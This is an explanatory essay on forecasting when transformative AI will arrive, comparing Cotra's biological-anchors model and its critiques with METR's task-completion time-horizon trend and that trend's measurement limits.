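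Cotra calls H the *effective horizon length*, which is roughly how much experience the model needs before it becomes clear whether it did well. A model that answers customers' calls mostly has to learn to write sensible sentences. Each guess can be checked immediately against the next word of a transcript, so the horizon may be only seconds. If a model has to learn how to pick up a new skill over several months, it might not be clear until the end whether its approach worked. Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible, and this was her biggest source of uncertainty. A horizon of about 30 seconds leads to 10^31 FLOP, while one of about a year leads to 10^38.

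She compared these results with three other biological quantities, or anchors:

- **Human lifetime.** A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, mainly because AI models need far more experience than people do.
- **Human genome.** The genome holds about 750 megabytes, so evolution found the design of the brain by searching through fairly short descriptions. This anchor assumes that a model needs only as many weights as the genome has bytes, but a horizon of years. Cotra was sceptical, because a similar calculation based on the mouse genome implied that a model able to learn new video games quickly would cost only about $2 million to train, and nobody had one.
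- **Evolution.** Cotra assumed that a typical ancestor had a nervous system like a tiny worm's, running at 10^4 FLOP/s, and that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. Over 10^16 seconds they would have performed 10^41 FLOP.

She then gave each anchor a weight:

| Anchor | Median training compute with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
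| Human genome | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of 9 hours to 32 years | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | | 10% |

The lifetime median is 10^28 FLOP rather than 10^27 because Cotra made an adjustment that resembles Grace's argument about passing parity uneventfully. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP and around $1 million to train. Cotra reasoned that if that much computation had been enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already. She therefore ruled out everything below 10^23 FLOP and lowered the probability of everything from there up to 10^27, which removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability.

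### Why the date came out too late

Cotra combined the anchors with forecasts of chip prices, spending and algorithmic progress. *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the result as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. The probability rises by about 19 percentage points per decade between 2031 and 2052, and by about 6 per decade for the rest of the century. The forecast is more concentrated than the even spread in the example, but it still covers most of a century. By 2022 Cotra had moved her own median earlier, to 2040.

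In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander attributes the late date mostly to Cotra's underestimate of algorithmic progress. She had assumed that methods would become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but their efficiency about tripled each year. She had based her estimate mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, then lowered their rate because she expected progress to be harder on a broad task than on a narrow test. She had also written that she spent the least time on this part of the model.

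Her assumptions implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year. A 2025 review by John Crox, which Alexander cites, put the actual figure at 10.7-fold. A simplified calculation shows the effect on the forecast. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, eleven orders of magnitude less than the anchor with the largest weight. Effective compute would grow by that much in 20 years at 3.6-fold a year, which gives 2040, and in 11 years at 10.7-fold, which gives 2031. Tom Davidson's later version of the model gave 2030 when Crox put in the newer growth rates.

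The choice of anchors mattered much less. According to Alexander, dropping every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the model's dates. As with dates for hardware parity, an error in the target matters much less than an error in the growth rate. Cotra's estimates of what the brain does were not the main cause of the error, but they also did little to prevent it.

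### Yudkowsky's critique

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), MIRI cofounder Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. The essay consists of imaginary conversations with forecasters, starting with Moravec, who in 1988 projected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with a human's range of abilities, for about 2010. Yudkowsky thought it safe to predict that AGI would come eventually, since the brain proves that the problem has a solution. But he argued that people can almost never predict when an invention will arrive until it is about two years away, and often not even then.

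His main objection was that the computation AGI needs depends on methods nobody has found yet, so the amount a brain uses is very weak evidence of how much that will be. He pointed out that Cotra's approach required about ten trillion times as much computation as the earlier estimates based on a single brain. If not knowing the methods can raise the estimate that much, a better method can bring it back down. He also thought Cotra's dates were too late, because if the methods of 2020 would only succeed in the 2050s, researchers would look for one that needed less computation and probably find it before then.

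Alexander's 2022 review paraphrases another complaint, that even two years before AGI arrives, someone will publish a biological estimate showing that it is 30 years away. Past forecasts fit this reasonably well. Moravec's 1988 forecast was 22 years ahead, Kurzweil's 2005 forecast for passing the Turing test was 24 years ahead, and Cotra's median was 32 years ahead. The review also replies on Open Philanthropy's behalf that Cotra's method would have pointed to around 2050 in earlier years too. If so, the method has not simply kept moving the date back, though the date could still be wrong.

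Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the specific criticisms but still found the method useful. He wanted it to set limits on the date of AI's arrival, as the title of Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* indicates. If training with as much computation as evolution used would be enough, AI should arrive no later than when someone can afford that much. A method that needs less computation would only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky's point about undiscovered methods is therefore a good objection to treating 2052 as the most likely date, but not to using it as the latest one.

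The limit is loose, because evolution's 10^41 FLOP is 15 orders of magnitude more than a training run of 10^26 FLOP. At Epoch AI's rate, falling chip prices alone would take 87 years to close that gap. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's model mostly restated the assumption that Moore's law would continue. Alexander replied that this was only one of many background assumptions, and that AGI now looks likely to arrive before the law breaks down. His reply is fair for the anchors that require less compute, but the complaint still applies to the evolution anchor, because a forecast that uses it has to assume many more decades of growth in chips, budgets or methods.

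Alexander finds that by 2026 there had been no change of method as large as Yudkowsky expected, and that progress had stayed smooth enough to measure in effective compute, as Cotra had assumed. But Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than the 2050s and to think that knowing the brain's computation would help little in predicting the date.

### Checking the lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to check, because training runs have now reached it. Without Cotra's factor of 1,000, it is:

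10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s turns this into 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. The table sets it beside some well-known models.

| Model | Training compute | Human lifetimes, at 10^24 FLOP each | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.2 | Play Go better than any person |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.3 | Translate, answer questions, write short programs |
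| GPT-4, 2023 | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 20 | Write longer programs and discuss almost any subject |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10^26 FLOP | under 100 | Complete software tasks that take a person hours or longer |

Models with broad abilities did appear once training compute approached a human lifetime's worth, and someone who predicted this in 2015 would look quite perceptive now. Their appearance at this scale is also evidence against the idea that useful general abilities need something like evolution's 10^41 FLOP.

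But it is too loose to support the method as a way of forecasting when AI will arrive. The range covers a factor of 10,000, and training compute growing fourfold a year takes six to seven years to cross it. The largest training runs crossed it between about 2017 and 2024, so any big advance in those years would have seemed to confirm the anchor. AlphaGo Zero also took nearly as much computation as GPT-3 but could only play Go, so the amount of computation didn't determine how general the result would be.

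The totals match partly because the AI systems trained on far more experience than a person gets but used far less computation per second of it. Cotra calculated that GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. GPT-3 used only about 3 × 10^12 FLOP for each second of that reading time, 300 times less than the brain estimate. AlphaStar trained on 10,000 lifetimes of play, with about 100,000 times less computation per second than a brain. The brain comparison gives no reason to expect these differences to roughly cancel.

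It is also unclear which computation to count. Cotra's anchors assume the methods of 2020, and methods have improved since. If they became three times as efficient each year, a 10^26 FLOP run in 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10^28 FLOP in 2020, a little above her lifetime median. If they became six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, it is equivalent to 5 × 10^30 FLOP, close to the anchor for neural networks with short horizons. The same models can therefore support either of two anchors that differ by a factor of 1,000. Transformative AI in Cotra's sense hasn't arrived, so a higher anchor could still be right.

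### Extrapolating performance instead

A forecaster can also leave out the brain and extrapolate what AI models can do. The best-known example comes from METR, and people often call it a new Moore's law. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve:

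probability of success = σ(β × log(h/t))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's *time horizon*. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the model has a 50 percent chance of success. GPT-5, from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

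METR (2026) reports that the longest horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or grew 3.3-fold a year. METR's latest figures, published in November 2026, are in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth a year, compared with 1.4-fold for transistor counts under Moore's law.

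Even people who work with these data have been surprised. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be under about 40 hours, or one working week. A month later, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. Cotra's forecast now looks too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) raises it to more than 100 hours, which may prove too high.

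Time horizons have clear advantages over the brain comparison. They measure what AI can do, so forecasters don't have to decide how many FLOP to assign to a synapse or how much AI progress comes from hardware. The trend includes the effects of better chips, larger budgets and better methods. People can also learn quickly that a forecast based on the trend is wrong, as Cotra did within two months, whereas forecasts of hardware parity took decades to test.

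The growth rate seems fairly reliable too. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) is a reanalysis that allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons were less certain, and a consistent error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too high or too low. At a doubling every 3.6 months, this would shift a forecast by only about four months.

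### What a longer horizon means

Equal steps on METR's scale are not equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks that took people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, but beyond that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. When the horizon doubles quickly, this may be partly because models are on an easy stretch of the scale.

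The longest tasks are also the hardest to measure. In January 2026 METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the times for the rest. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. It added longer and more open-ended tasks for the November update.

METR's main tasks are self-contained and have answers a computer can check, unlike most jobs. METR compares its human times to those of a new employee or freelancer, because people who already know a project can often finish the same work sooner. Models also did worse on messier tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes weaker results in the November update on some work that depends more on judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations,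 but METR's staff found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Data from AI companies suggest that the difference between tests and real work is large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) examined models' time horizons, the task lengths at which they succeed 80 percent of the time. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would mean a delay of only 18 months if real work improved as fast as test results. But Naam finds that between June and October 2026 the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than the extrapolations, and at those rates the delay keeps getting longer.

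Time horizons share a weakness with the brain comparison, because a forecaster still has to choose a target and assume that the growth rate will last. METR finds no sign of a slowdown so far, but the early part of an S-curve would look the same. The table starts from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026 and applies both of METR's doubling times.

| Target horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
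|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | mid-2027 | early 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | mid-2028 | early 2030 |

These dates are much closer together than the dates for matching the brain, but they are forecasts of scores on software tasks. Nobody knows what horizon would amount to human-level AI, just as nobody knew how many FLOP/s would. The AI Futures team, a group of forecasters cited by Alexander, guessed that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months to begin seriously improving itself.

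Cotra doubts that time horizons still make sense for very long tasks. One person has to hold all the details of a one-hour debugging job in mind, but a team can divide a year-long software project into many shorter pieces. If every long project could be divided neatly, AI models that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks dividing projects this way probably won't fully work, because the people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it. Dividing a six-month project into pieces that workers could complete without that understanding might take two months.
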